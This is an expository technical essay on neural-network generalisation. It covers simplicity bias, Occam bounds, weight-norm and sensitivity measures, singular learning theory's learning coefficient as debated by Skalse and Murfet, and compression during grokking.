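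Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is uncomputable, meaning that no general method can find it for every string. Researchers therefore substitute the compressed length given by a method such as Lempel–Ziv, which looks for repeated patterns. A compressor can miss structure that a program captures. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but Lempel–Ziv compresses them no better than random digits.

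Complexity also depends on the machine. A result called the invariance theorem limits this dependence, because for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $M$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le M$$

for every string $x$. The constant becomes unimportant for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones. With modulus 5, the Python program has 52 characters, or 416 bits, while the table itself takes only 58. Measured in Python, the rule is no simpler than an arbitrary table of that size. This bears out Furman's remark that any notion of a simple function depends on implementations, since someone has to choose the machine on which the programs run.

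### The Occam bound

A short description matters for generalisation because of a theorem often called the Occam bound. Choose a code before seeing the training data, so that each function $f$ gets a codeword of $L(f)$ bits and no codeword is the beginning of another. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and draw $n$ training examples independently. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the code satisfies

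$$R(f)-\hat R_S(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{L(f)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For one function chosen in advance, the chance that its generalisation gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this expression equal to $\delta\,2^{-L(f)}$, the failure probability allowed for each function, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the right-hand side of the bound. Because no codeword begins another, the numbers $2^{-L(f)}$ add up to at most 1, so the chance that the bound fails for at least one function is at most $\delta$. Functions with longer codewords get a smaller share of the failure probability and therefore a weaker guarantee.

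A network with half a million 32-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write out. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 10.5, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. If the network's function has a 2,000-bit codeword, the bound is about 0.12. Writing out the raw weights gives a bound below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 weights, so counting parameters gives no guarantee for larger networks.

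The theorem allows any code that is fixed in advance. Here are three descriptions of addition modulo 113, with 3,831 training pairs and $\delta=0.05$:

| Description | Length in bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Python program | 464 | 0.21 |
| List of all 12,769 answers | 87,087 | 2.8 |
| Weights of the lookup network | 138,926,720 | 112 |

All three bounds are true, but only the one for the Python program is informative. It also applies to the lookup network, because the best bound from any description of a function holds for all its implementations. Functions that make no mistakes on the training pairs also have a sharper bound, $(L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which limits the risk of addition to 0.085.

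Someone who isn't sure which code will work best can combine several. With four codes, two extra bits at the start of each codeword are enough to show which code follows. But the formula doesn't hold if the code is designed after seeing the data. For example, such a code could give a one-bit codeword to the function that is right on the training pairs and answers 0 everywhere else. The formula would then give a maximum gap of 0.022, when the real gap is 0.69.

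Wilson states the theorem with a prior probability $P(f)$ in place of the code, so that $\ln(1/P(f))$ replaces $L(f)\ln2$. He stresses that the prior need not play any part in training and that a badly chosen one only makes the bound looser. For large networks, the procedure that he recommends is to train the network, measure its training error, compress the weights into a file, and use the file's size as the length of the code. He reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. (If compression changes some of the answers, the guarantee covers the compressed network, which computes a slightly different function.)

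Wilson also reports that larger networks can often be stored in less memory after training than smaller ones. In those cases the description gets shorter as the parameter count grows, and he calls the count a poor proxy for complexity.

Even the best of these bounds guarantees only that if a learner returns a function that fits the data and has a short description, that function will do well on new data. It does not explain why training would find such a function rather than another that fits.

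### Why random weights might favour simple functions

One proposed answer is that simple functions have far more implementations. Valle Pérez and colleagues made this argument in 2018, drawing on a theorem about random programs. Suppose someone feeds random bits to a universal machine that needs no marker for the end of a program. The machine will read a particular program of $K$ bits with probability $2^{-K}$, so the probability $P(x)$ of printing a string $x$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. Leonid Levin proved that it cannot be much higher:

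$$2^{-K(x)}\le P(x)\le2^{-K(x)+O(1)}$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on $x$. A string that is 20 bits simpler than another is therefore about a million times as likely to appear, give or take that constant.

A neural network is not a universal machine, but part of the theorem survives. Dingle and colleagues consider any fixed map from a finite set of inputs to outputs. Anyone who has the map can run through all its inputs and work out the probability of every output. She can then use a code that gives an output of probability $P(x)$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(x))$ bits. Every probable output therefore has a short description, given the map. If the map itself is simple, the output is simple too. Dingle and colleagues turned this into an approximate rule:

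$$P(x)\lesssim2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

Here $\tilde K$ is complexity measured with a compressor, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map. The map must also be non-linear and have many more inputs than outputs, and its outputs must not merely look random, as the digits of π do.

They tested the rule on several systems, including the folding of RNA molecules 55 letters long. Half of all the letter sequences folded into fewer than 0.1 per cent of the possible shapes, and these common shapes were simple. A map based on a random 32 × 32 matrix spread its inputs just as unevenly over its outputs, but its common outputs were not simple. The matrix takes many bits to describe, so an output can have a short description given the matrix and still be complex. Unevenness alone therefore does not make a map favour simple outputs.

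For a neural network, the map takes a setting of the weights and returns a function. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, one binary output and about 2,000 parameters. Its 128 possible inputs allow $2^{128}$ functions, about $3\times10^{38}$, and the network can express nearly all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

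If every function were equally likely, there would be almost no chance of drawing the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and all the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the probability of a function is inversely proportional to its rank:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}\approx\frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though they could observe only the upper part of that range. They also argue that once a network can express every function, adding parameters should hardly change these probabilities. This would explain why very large networks need not overfit.

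The probability $P(f)$ is the share of weight space that implements $f$, so all implementations of $f$ have the same $P(f)$. It can also serve as the prior in a bound on risk. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of this kind for a learner that draws random weights until they fit all $m$ training examples. If $P(S)$ is the probability that one draw fits them all, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's average error $\epsilon$ satisfies

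$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln(1/P(S))+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and random weights fit them with probability $P(S)=e^{-1000}$, or about one in $10^{434}$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the average error is still only 9.6 per cent. If the labels are random and there are ten classes, $P(S)$ might be about $10^{-10{,}000}$, and the bound rises to 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. Unlike parameter count, this measure distinguishes the two cases, so it passes Zhang and colleagues' test.

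### Changing the strength of the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability does not establish that the bias towards simple functions causes good generalisation, because another property of the network could be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this bias in tanh networks, where larger random weights push the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime and weaken its preference for simple functions. In ReLU networks, the size of the random weights hardly affects this preference.

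The experiment used the same seven binary inputs and networks with ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. The standard deviation of the starting weights ranged from 1 to 8. The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks that started with small weights did much better than those that started with large ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training inputs did no better than chance.

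Even the networks with large starting weights strongly preferred simple functions. By the researchers' estimate, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. This was not enough, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability at complexity $K$ is proportional to

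$$2^K\times2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When $\alpha=1$, the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases cancels the decline in each function's probability, so random weights are about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at any other. When $\alpha=0.9$, the functions at a given level are collectively 1,024 times as likely as those 100 bits simpler. The tanh networks with small starting weights were close to the $\alpha=1$ case.

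Mingard and colleagues also imposed a hard limit on complexity and discarded every learned function that exceeded it. As they relaxed the limit beyond the complexity of the target, the error of the unbiased learner rose steadily, while that of the strongly biased network hardly changed. Access to complex functions therefore did little harm to a learner that seldom chose them. Wilson makes the same point with a polynomial of very high order, whose higher terms carry a heavier penalty. This model fits a straight line to linear data, but can use the higher terms when the data require them.

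The starting weights may affect training in other ways, as they do in Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's explanation of grokking. But Mingard and colleagues also checked whether the bias predicted which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $m=64$, this is 0.0012, so the function has to be about 850 times as probable as the correct one before training to be equally probable afterwards. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and multiplied their probability before training by their probability of fitting the examples. This gave a good prediction of the complexity of the functions that trained networks returned, for both small and large starting weights.

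Evidence from larger problems is less direct. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights again produced more complex functions before training and higher error afterwards. The researchers could not calculate the predicted distribution for these networks, so they argue from their similarity to the smaller networks.

### Random sampling and gradient descent

People train useful networks with gradient descent rather than by drawing random weights until they fit. $P(f)$ can therefore explain generalisation only if gradient descent finds the fitting functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this, stating informally that stochastic gradient descent samples the weights with zero training error "close to uniformly".

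*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle Pérez, Skalse and Louis, tested the assumption on standard networks and datasets. For each function $f$, the researchers estimated how often training on a set $S$ led to $f$, and compared this with

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

which is the probability of $f$ among random weights that fit $S$. The two probabilities correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of functions dominated both. The researchers concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of inductive bias, although it has smaller effects of its own. Wilson cites an even blunter test by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who did draw random weights until the loss was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent.

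These results limit how much of generalisation the path of training can explain, at least in the cases studied, but the path can still matter. Two networks that compute the same function with different weights can learn different things from the same new example, and $P(f)$ cannot predict this because it is the same for both. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) also finds that training eventually stops resembling random sampling, and that networks then learn new internal features. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 may come from biases that the optimiser adds.

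### Which functions count as simple

The rule of Dingle and colleagues gives only an upper bound on a function's probability. It implies that common functions are simple, but a simple function can still be rare. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that many outputs of real maps fall far below the bound. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, such outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Since few inputs are simple, these outputs cannot account for much of the total probability. A randomly drawn function will therefore usually lie near the bound, but a particular target function may lie far below it.

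Parity is a function that is simple for a Python interpreter but can be complicated for a neural network. The parity of seven binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so a short program can compute it by adding the inputs and taking the remainder after division by 2. Mingard's thesis studies a simplified network whose weights correspond exactly to logical formulas made of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D". With random weights, this network is more likely to compute functions that have short formulas of this type. The shortest such formula for the parity of seven inputs has 64 alternatives with seven conditions each, and the thesis singles out parity as a function on which networks generalise badly. Simplicity here is measured relative to the architecture, which plays the part of the reference machine.

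Modular arithmetic is another example. In Python, $x+y$ modulo 97 takes eight characters, `(x+y)%97`, and $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97 takes 17, a difference of only 72 bits. But the networks that Power and colleagues trained generalised on the sum and only memorised the polynomial, so the kind of simplicity they favoured was not program length in Python.

The simplified network in Mingard's thesis also connects measures of functions with measures of weights, because the length of a function's shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute it. For that architecture, this smallest norm is a property of the function, although a particular implementation can have a larger norm. Weight decay pushes training towards the smallest norm and so strengthens the preference for functions with short formulas. In the thesis, weight decay significantly improves generalisation.

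The bias also explains little about why one good image classifier outperforms another. Training on mirrored or cropped copies of images, a common form of data augmentation, can improve accuracy a good deal without changing the architecture or its parameter-function map. Mingard and colleagues treat augmentation and the choice of architecture as a "2nd-order question" about how to improve a network that already generalises. They ask why networks with so many parameters generalise at all. For that question, the evidence that random weights favour simple functions is fairly strong on small networks.

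Simplicity helps only if the task has a simple solution. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible target functions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long resisted one, because such solutions often depend on superficial features that work on the training data and on test data from the same source but fail elsewhere. The researchers use a deliberately small network to detect these shortcuts, reasoning that it should be unable to solve a hard problem. Both points are consistent with the Occam bound, which guarantees low risk only on the distribution that supplied the training examples.

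## Measuring simplicity by implementation

In the comments under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman claimed that any notion of a simple function depends on implementations. This is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which varies with the choice of machine. Other measures are defined using a network's weights, but some of these depend only on the function the network computes. A few measures need no implementation, so Furman's claim is too strong, though a weaker version holds.

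### Three costs of one function

A network that multiplies its input $x$ by $u$ and then by $v$ computes $ax$, where $a=uv$. Weight decay penalises the quantity $(u^2+v^2)/2$. There are at least three ways to turn this penalty into a measure of simplicity.

The actual cost is the cost of the network's own weights, which is about 50 for the setting (10, 0.1). The least cost is the lowest cost of any weights that compute the same function. For $ax$ it is $|a|$, because $(|u|-|v|)^2$ is never negative and so $(u^2+v^2)/2$ is never less than $|uv|$. For $a=1$ the least cost is 1, which the setting (1, 1) achieves. The volume is the share of weight space that gives the function. When weights are continuous, the weights that give an exact product have zero volume, so the table below gives the share of weights whose product lies within 0.01 of $a$, when $u$ and $v$ come from a normal distribution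 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Function | One implementation | Its actual cost | Least cost | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 0) | 12.5 | 0 | 3.6% |
| $x$ | (10, 0.1) | 50.0 | 1 | 0.27% |
| $2x$ | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.07% |

The actual cost can differ between implementations of the same function, and here it ranks the three functions differently from the other measures. The least cost and the volume are the same for every implementation of a function, so Kolchinsky could rightly call them measures of the function. Furman could also rightly reply that calculating them requires knowing the architecture, since the least cost is a minimum over implementations and the volume is a total over them.

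Training can bring the actual cost down to the least cost. With weight decay and very small steps, the difference $u^2-v^2$ shrinks exponentially, whatever the training data, so the two weights end up the same size. Without weight decay, this difference never changes. A network that starts at (10, 0.1) then has an actual cost of about 50 or more throughout training, even if it ends up computing 0. The least cost therefore fairly describes a learner's bias only if training brings the actual cost close to it.

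### A weight cost with no weights in it

For some architectures, the least cost has a formula that mentions only the function. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found one for networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many ReLUs as they need. The cost is half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the biases. The least cost of a function $f$ is then

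$$\bar R(f)=\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right)$$

The integral adds up the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope, whether upward or downward. It comes from the same inequality as before. A unit with incoming weight $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ bends the function at one point and changes its slope there by $|w_1w_2|$, which is also the minimum of half the sum of the unit's squared weights when they are rescaled without changing the function. The second term adds the slopes at the far left and far right. It is needed because the integral is zero for the straight line $x$, but a network has to build $x$ as $[x]_+-[-x]_+$, for which half the sum of squared weights is at least 2.

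Suppose the data are a row of points at height 0, one at every whole number from 1 to 10. The constant function 0 fits them and has a penalty of 0. A function that is 0 except for a spike of height 1 between two of the points also fits them. If the spike rises over a distance of 0.1 and falls over another 0.1, the slope changes by 10, then 20, then 10, so the penalty is 40. A learner that minimises training loss plus this penalty will therefore never produce the spike.

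Savarese and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, penalising the weights is equivalent to penalising $\bar R(f)$. About as many hidden units as data points are enough for this equivalence to hold. The result supports Kolchinsky's view, because a bias naturally described in terms of weights also has an exact description in terms of functions.

However, the formula still depends on the architecture. Savarese and colleagues say that penalising the biases too would change the result substantially. For networks with several inputs, *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that replaces the second derivative with a more complicated expression built from higher derivatives and integrals over planes.

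Joining the data points with straight lines always gives a fit that minimises this measure, but other fits often do too. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a small weight penalty. Both reached the minimum, 4.35, but computed different functions. Two functions that are equally simple by this measure can therefore have different risks, and which has the lower risk depends on whether the true rule bends sharply or gradually.

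### Measures that need no implementation

The average sensitivity of a function of binary inputs is the number of digits that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. It is easy to calculate from a list of the function's outputs, and so is the Fourier degree. If each digit is written as 1 or −1, the function can be expressed in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct digits. The Fourier degree is the largest number of digits in any of these products.

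| Function of seven binary digits | Fourier degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first digit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 7 | 2.2 |
| Outputs chosen at random | Usually 7 | About 3.5 |
| Parity | 7 | 7 |

Filling in this table doesn't require choosing a programming language, a universal machine or an architecture. Fourier degree arguably still refers to an implementation, because a sum of products is itself a way to compute the function. Sensitivity is less open to this objection because it only compares outputs. If Furman meant that every measure of a function's simplicity refers to implementations, sensitivity is a counterexample.

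Such a measure does not necessarily predict generalisation. For parity, sensitivity is a better guide than program length in Python. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, so by this measure it is more complex than a random function. But this result depends on how the inputs are written. Replacing the seventh digit with the parity of all seven turns the task into copying that digit, and its sensitivity falls to 1.

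Modular arithmetic gives a sharper example. One can mark the cells of the addition table modulo 113 where the answer is some chosen number, then break the pattern of marks into waves. Each wave has a frequency for the first number and a frequency for the second, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. Addition needs only the 113 pairs in which the two frequencies are equal, while multiplication, for any answer except 0, needs all 12,769. By this count addition is very simple and multiplication is as complex as it could be. But without 0, multiplication modulo 113 is just addition modulo 112 with the numbers renamed. A network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol can't use the names, so the two tasks should be about equally hard for it. The count therefore predicts difficulty only if one already knows the right order for the numbers.

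A weaker version of Furman's claim still holds. Some measures of a function's simplicity don't depend on its implementation, but one has to examine the learner, including its architecture and how it receives inputs, to know which measure describes the learner's bias.

### The local learning coefficient

Furman's preferred tools come from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, and adjusts each probability according to how well that setting predicts the data. The result is a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, rather than a single network. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian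 learning as the best understood learning method for such models, and distinguishes it from stochastic gradient descent.

Suppose certain weights compute the true function. How many of the weights around them are nearly as good? Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

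The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (not the weight-decay strength, for which people use the same letter), and $m$ is its multiplicity. A low $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights don't need to be very precise. In an ordinary model with $d$ parameters and no redundancy, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so people read $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed $\lambda$ as a complexity measure for neural networks.

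Rescaling the weights without changing the function does not affect the learning coefficient. In the network that computes $uvx$, the coefficient is ½ at both $(u,v)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, although the curvature is 50 times as large at the second setting. But the coefficient can differ between other implementations of one function. Suppose a model computes $uv^2x$, the right output is always 0, and the excess loss is $(uv^2)^2$. The settings $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ both give exactly 0. Near $(0,1)$ the loss grows as $u^2$, so the coefficient is ½, while near $(1,0)$ it grows as $v^4$, so the coefficient is ¼.

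| Largest excess loss allowed | Range for $u$ near (0, 1) | Range for $v$ near (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | ±0.01 | ±0.1 |
| 0.00000001 | ±0.0001 | ±0.01 |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ¼ |

When the allowance falls by a factor of 10,000, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second only by a factor of 10.

Watanabe's formula for the free energy connects this to learning. The free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to $n$ examples:

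$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss of the best weights on the examples, and $O(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The same formula applies to the region around each solution, and regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability. In the example above, both regions have the same loss, so the posterior probability of the region around (1, 0), relative to that of the other, grows in proportion to $n^{1/4}$. After 10,000 examples, the ratio is ten times some constant.

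For a Bayesian learner, the coefficient also predicts error. With enough data, the expected excess loss on a new example is about $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the lowest coefficient among all the weights that compute the true function. This is consistent with the argument that equal functions have equal risk. The weights (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have exactly zero excess risk, and the learner's excess loss of $\lambda/n$ arises because it still averages over imperfect weights nearby.

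### Skalse's polynomial

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) denied that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. He argued that a learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Skalse, who had worked on the bias of random weights towards simple functions, did not object to treating networks as Bayesian learners, since he thought gradient descent was similar enough to Bayesian learning. He also objected that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where he thought classical theory already explained generalisation, while the puzzle is why networks do well with relatively few examples.

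To show that a low coefficient need not mean a simple function, Skalse described a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth power. In the comments, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, listed the weights that give 0 and those that give $x^4$. His list fits the map

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4$$

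Suppose the only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$. The constant function 1 and $x^4$ both fit it. The constant is simpler, but Skalse argued that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged. Learning would then favour the more complex function.

Murfet wrote that he was not sure which solution had the lower learning coefficient, $\lambda$. The following calculation, which is neither his nor Skalse's, suggests that the example does not work as intended. Suppose the inputs take at least five different values, so that an error in any of the polynomial's five coefficients raises the loss. The excess loss then behaves like the sum of the five squared errors. A product of different weights contributes ½ to $\lambda$, whether or not its target is zero. The five products share no weights, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for every polynomial the learner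 can express.

Only the multiplicities differ. A product of $k$ weights can reach zero in $k$ ways, one for each weight. It adds $k-1$ to $m-1$ if its target is zero, and nothing otherwise. For the constant 1, the products for the four higher powers must all be zero, so $m-1=1+2+3+4=10$ and the multiplicity $m$ is 11. For $x^4$, the last product isn't zero, so $m-1=1+2+3=6$ and the multiplicity is 7. The functions $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ have multiplicities of 10, 9 and 8.

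A higher multiplicity lowers the free energy, so this learner slightly favours the simpler functions. With 10,000 examples, the constant is about 7,200 times as probable as $x^4$, ignoring constants that the formula leaves out. If the input really is always 1, only the sum of the five coefficients matters. Every solution then has a learning coefficient of ½ and a multiplicity of 1, so the theory does not distinguish them.

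Skalse's general point still holds, as a smaller example shows. Let $f(x)=s^3+tx^4$, with parameters $s$ and $t$. If the true function is the constant 1, the learning coefficient is ½ + ½ = 1. If the true function is $x^4$, then $s$ has to be 0, where $s^3$ is very flat, and the coefficient is 1/6 + ½ = 2/3, which is lower even though $x^4$ is the more complex function.

Murfet accepted from the start that one could build such a learner. He replied that the coefficient was never meant to measure a function's complexity apart from any model. Kolmogorov complexity measures what it takes to specify a machine from nothing. The learning coefficient measures what it takes to refine weights that are already almost right, and this depends on the model. He then separated two questions:

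- how it is possible for a model with far more parameters than examples to generalise well;
- why neural networks in particular do so on the data that people care about.

Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question but is far from answering the second. Skalse agreed that this was his criticism, adding "I could not have described it better myself". He did not find the first question very mysterious. Murfet said that he had met people who believed the theory had settled the second question, and that some popular accounts had encouraged this belief.

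In a comment that another user posted for him, Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory ignores the parameter-function map. He argued that the coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map together, and that Skalse's polynomial was supposed to be a problem for the theory because of its map. Forré is right about $\lambda$. But the theorem that the error falls as $\lambda/n$ holds for every suitable map, so it cannot by itself explain why a neural network's map should give low values of $\lambda$ on real tasks. For the 15-parameter learner, the theorem predicts an excess loss of $2.5/n$, where 15 independent parameters would give $7.5/n$. This prediction is correct for a learner that can express only polynomials with five coefficients, but it doesn't depend on whether the true polynomial is simple.

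Murfet and Skalse's remaining disagreement was about research strategy. Murfet thought it useful to reduce the second question to why the loss, the learning coefficient and a related quantity called the singular fluctuation are low for networks on natural data. Skalse thought the parameter-function map was a more direct route, though he expected low learning coefficients to go with simple functions in real neural networks. If they do, the coefficient would predict generalisation on tasks with simple solutions, but the theory itself doesn't show that low coefficients go with simple functions.

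Another commenter thought that Skalse had conceded too much on gradient descent. The commenter argued that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise, and that nobody can explain this without accepting that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling are very different. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so Bayesian sampling should sometimes find it too, and asked whether anyone had compared how often the two methods find it.

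### Two programs with the same output

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply the theory to the question on which Furman and Kolchinsky disagree. They argue that Bayesian learning can distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, "contrary to a purely functional view of inference".

Murfet and Troiani study Turing machines rather than neural networks. A Turing machine follows a table of rules, each of which specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. A universal machine runs it by reading these rules from a tape. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each entry with some probability, and they use these probabilities as weights. When they are all zero, the weights describe an ordinary program. Nearby weights describe slightly unreliable versions of the same program, so the local learning coefficient depends on how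 much harm misreadings do.

If two programs give the right output on every input, their losses are equal on any dataset. The first term of the free energy then cancels, and with enough data the posterior favours the program with the lower coefficient. If the coefficients are 4 and 6, the difference favours the first program by a factor of $n^2$, which is 100 million after 10,000 examples. A program that can correct errors in reading its own rules will tend to have a low coefficient, because small errors hardly affect its output.

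Murfet and Troiani analyse a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. There are 30 ways to misread a single entry, and 24 of them never change the answer. For example, once the machine has read an A it stays in its accepting state, so it doesn't matter which letter it then writes. Two combinations of the other six misreadings also cancel out, so the loss curves upward in only four of the 30 directions. If only the 24 harmless misreadings can vary, the coefficient is at most 6, whereas 24 independent parameters would give 12.

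So a Bayesian learner can come to prefer one implementation to another from input–output examples alone. This preference affects risk only if the two programs compute different functions, since otherwise the learner's predictions are the same whichever it favours. Murfet and Troiani point out that a learner can favour a slightly wrong program with a low coefficient over a correct one until there is enough data. Suppose the wrong program has an excess loss of 0.01 per example and a coefficient lower by 5. By the two main terms of the formula, the learner favours the wrong program until there are about 4,200 examples. This resembles ungrokking, in which a network switched from a correct rule to one that was simpler to implement when the training set became too small.

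The measure depends on the universal machine as well as the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up its result in a built-in table instead of running it, so the structure of that part has no effect on the coefficient. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable theorem for their measure, and they think it unreasonable to expect a single correct one.

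### From learning coefficients to code length

A later paper brings the two kinds of simplicity into one formula. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, start from the Solomonoff distribution $M$, the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints a given string of data. They prove that for $n$ independent examples $X^n$ from a suitable source,

$$-\log M(X^n)\le nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

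for every Bayesian model that a computer can run and that meets the theory's conditions. The right-hand side is the free energy again.

The proof constructs a single program that imitates the Bayesian learner. The program uses random bits to choose a region of weight space, prints an example from the model at the centre of that region, then chooses a smaller region inside it, and so on. It therefore specifies the weights only as finely as the number of examples requires. Where many weights are nearly equivalent, a coarse choice is enough and takes few bits. With 10,000 examples, a model with $\lambda=2.5$ needs about 33 bits and one with $\lambda=7.5$ about 100, counting only the $\lambda\log n$ term. The length of the program that describes the model is part of the constant.

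The inequality guarantees that data with a low coefficient in a simply described model have a short description. The converse does not hold, because data can have a short description for reasons that the model does not capture. In the learner $s^3+tx^4$, the constant 1 has the higher coefficient, although a very short program can print it. This is consistent with Skalse's criticism. Troiani and Murfet also cite a 2025 paper, *Compressibility measures complexity*, that links the learning coefficient to how far a network can be compressed.

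### Compressed size during grokking

One can also measure a trained network's simplicity by compressing it and checking the file size. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, did this throughout training on modular multiplication and similar tasks. Compressing the raw weights is not very informative, because most of the file would be noise left over from the random starting weights and training. They first simplified the weights, keeping the change in training loss below a fixed amount, and then compressed the result. This gave files 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler methods did.

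In regularised networks, the compressed size rose while the network memorised its examples and fell as it generalised. In unregularised networks, it rose and stayed high, and these networks never generalised during training. The pattern was the same for several limits on the change in loss.

DeMoss and colleagues argue that a network's compressed size is a better guide to its simplicity than the size of its weights. A weight that ranges up to $r$ with a precision of $\delta$ can store $\log_2(r/\delta)$ bits. If $r$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 1/1,024, the weight can store ten bits, and halving the range removes only one. Weight decay shrinks the range but doesn't limit the precision, so a network can keep most of its stored information. To limit the precision too, the researchers added random noise to the weights during training. They also penalised a measure of how many independent directions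 the weight matrices use.

These results show that compressed size falls during grokking, but they are weaker evidence that the fall causes or predicts it. The size fell while the network was generalising, so it gave no clear advance warning. The comparison with unregularised networks doesn't isolate the effect of compressibility, because noise and penalties also change training in other ways. Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok without weight decay by changing how the loss was computed, and it would be useful to know whether their compressed size fell too.

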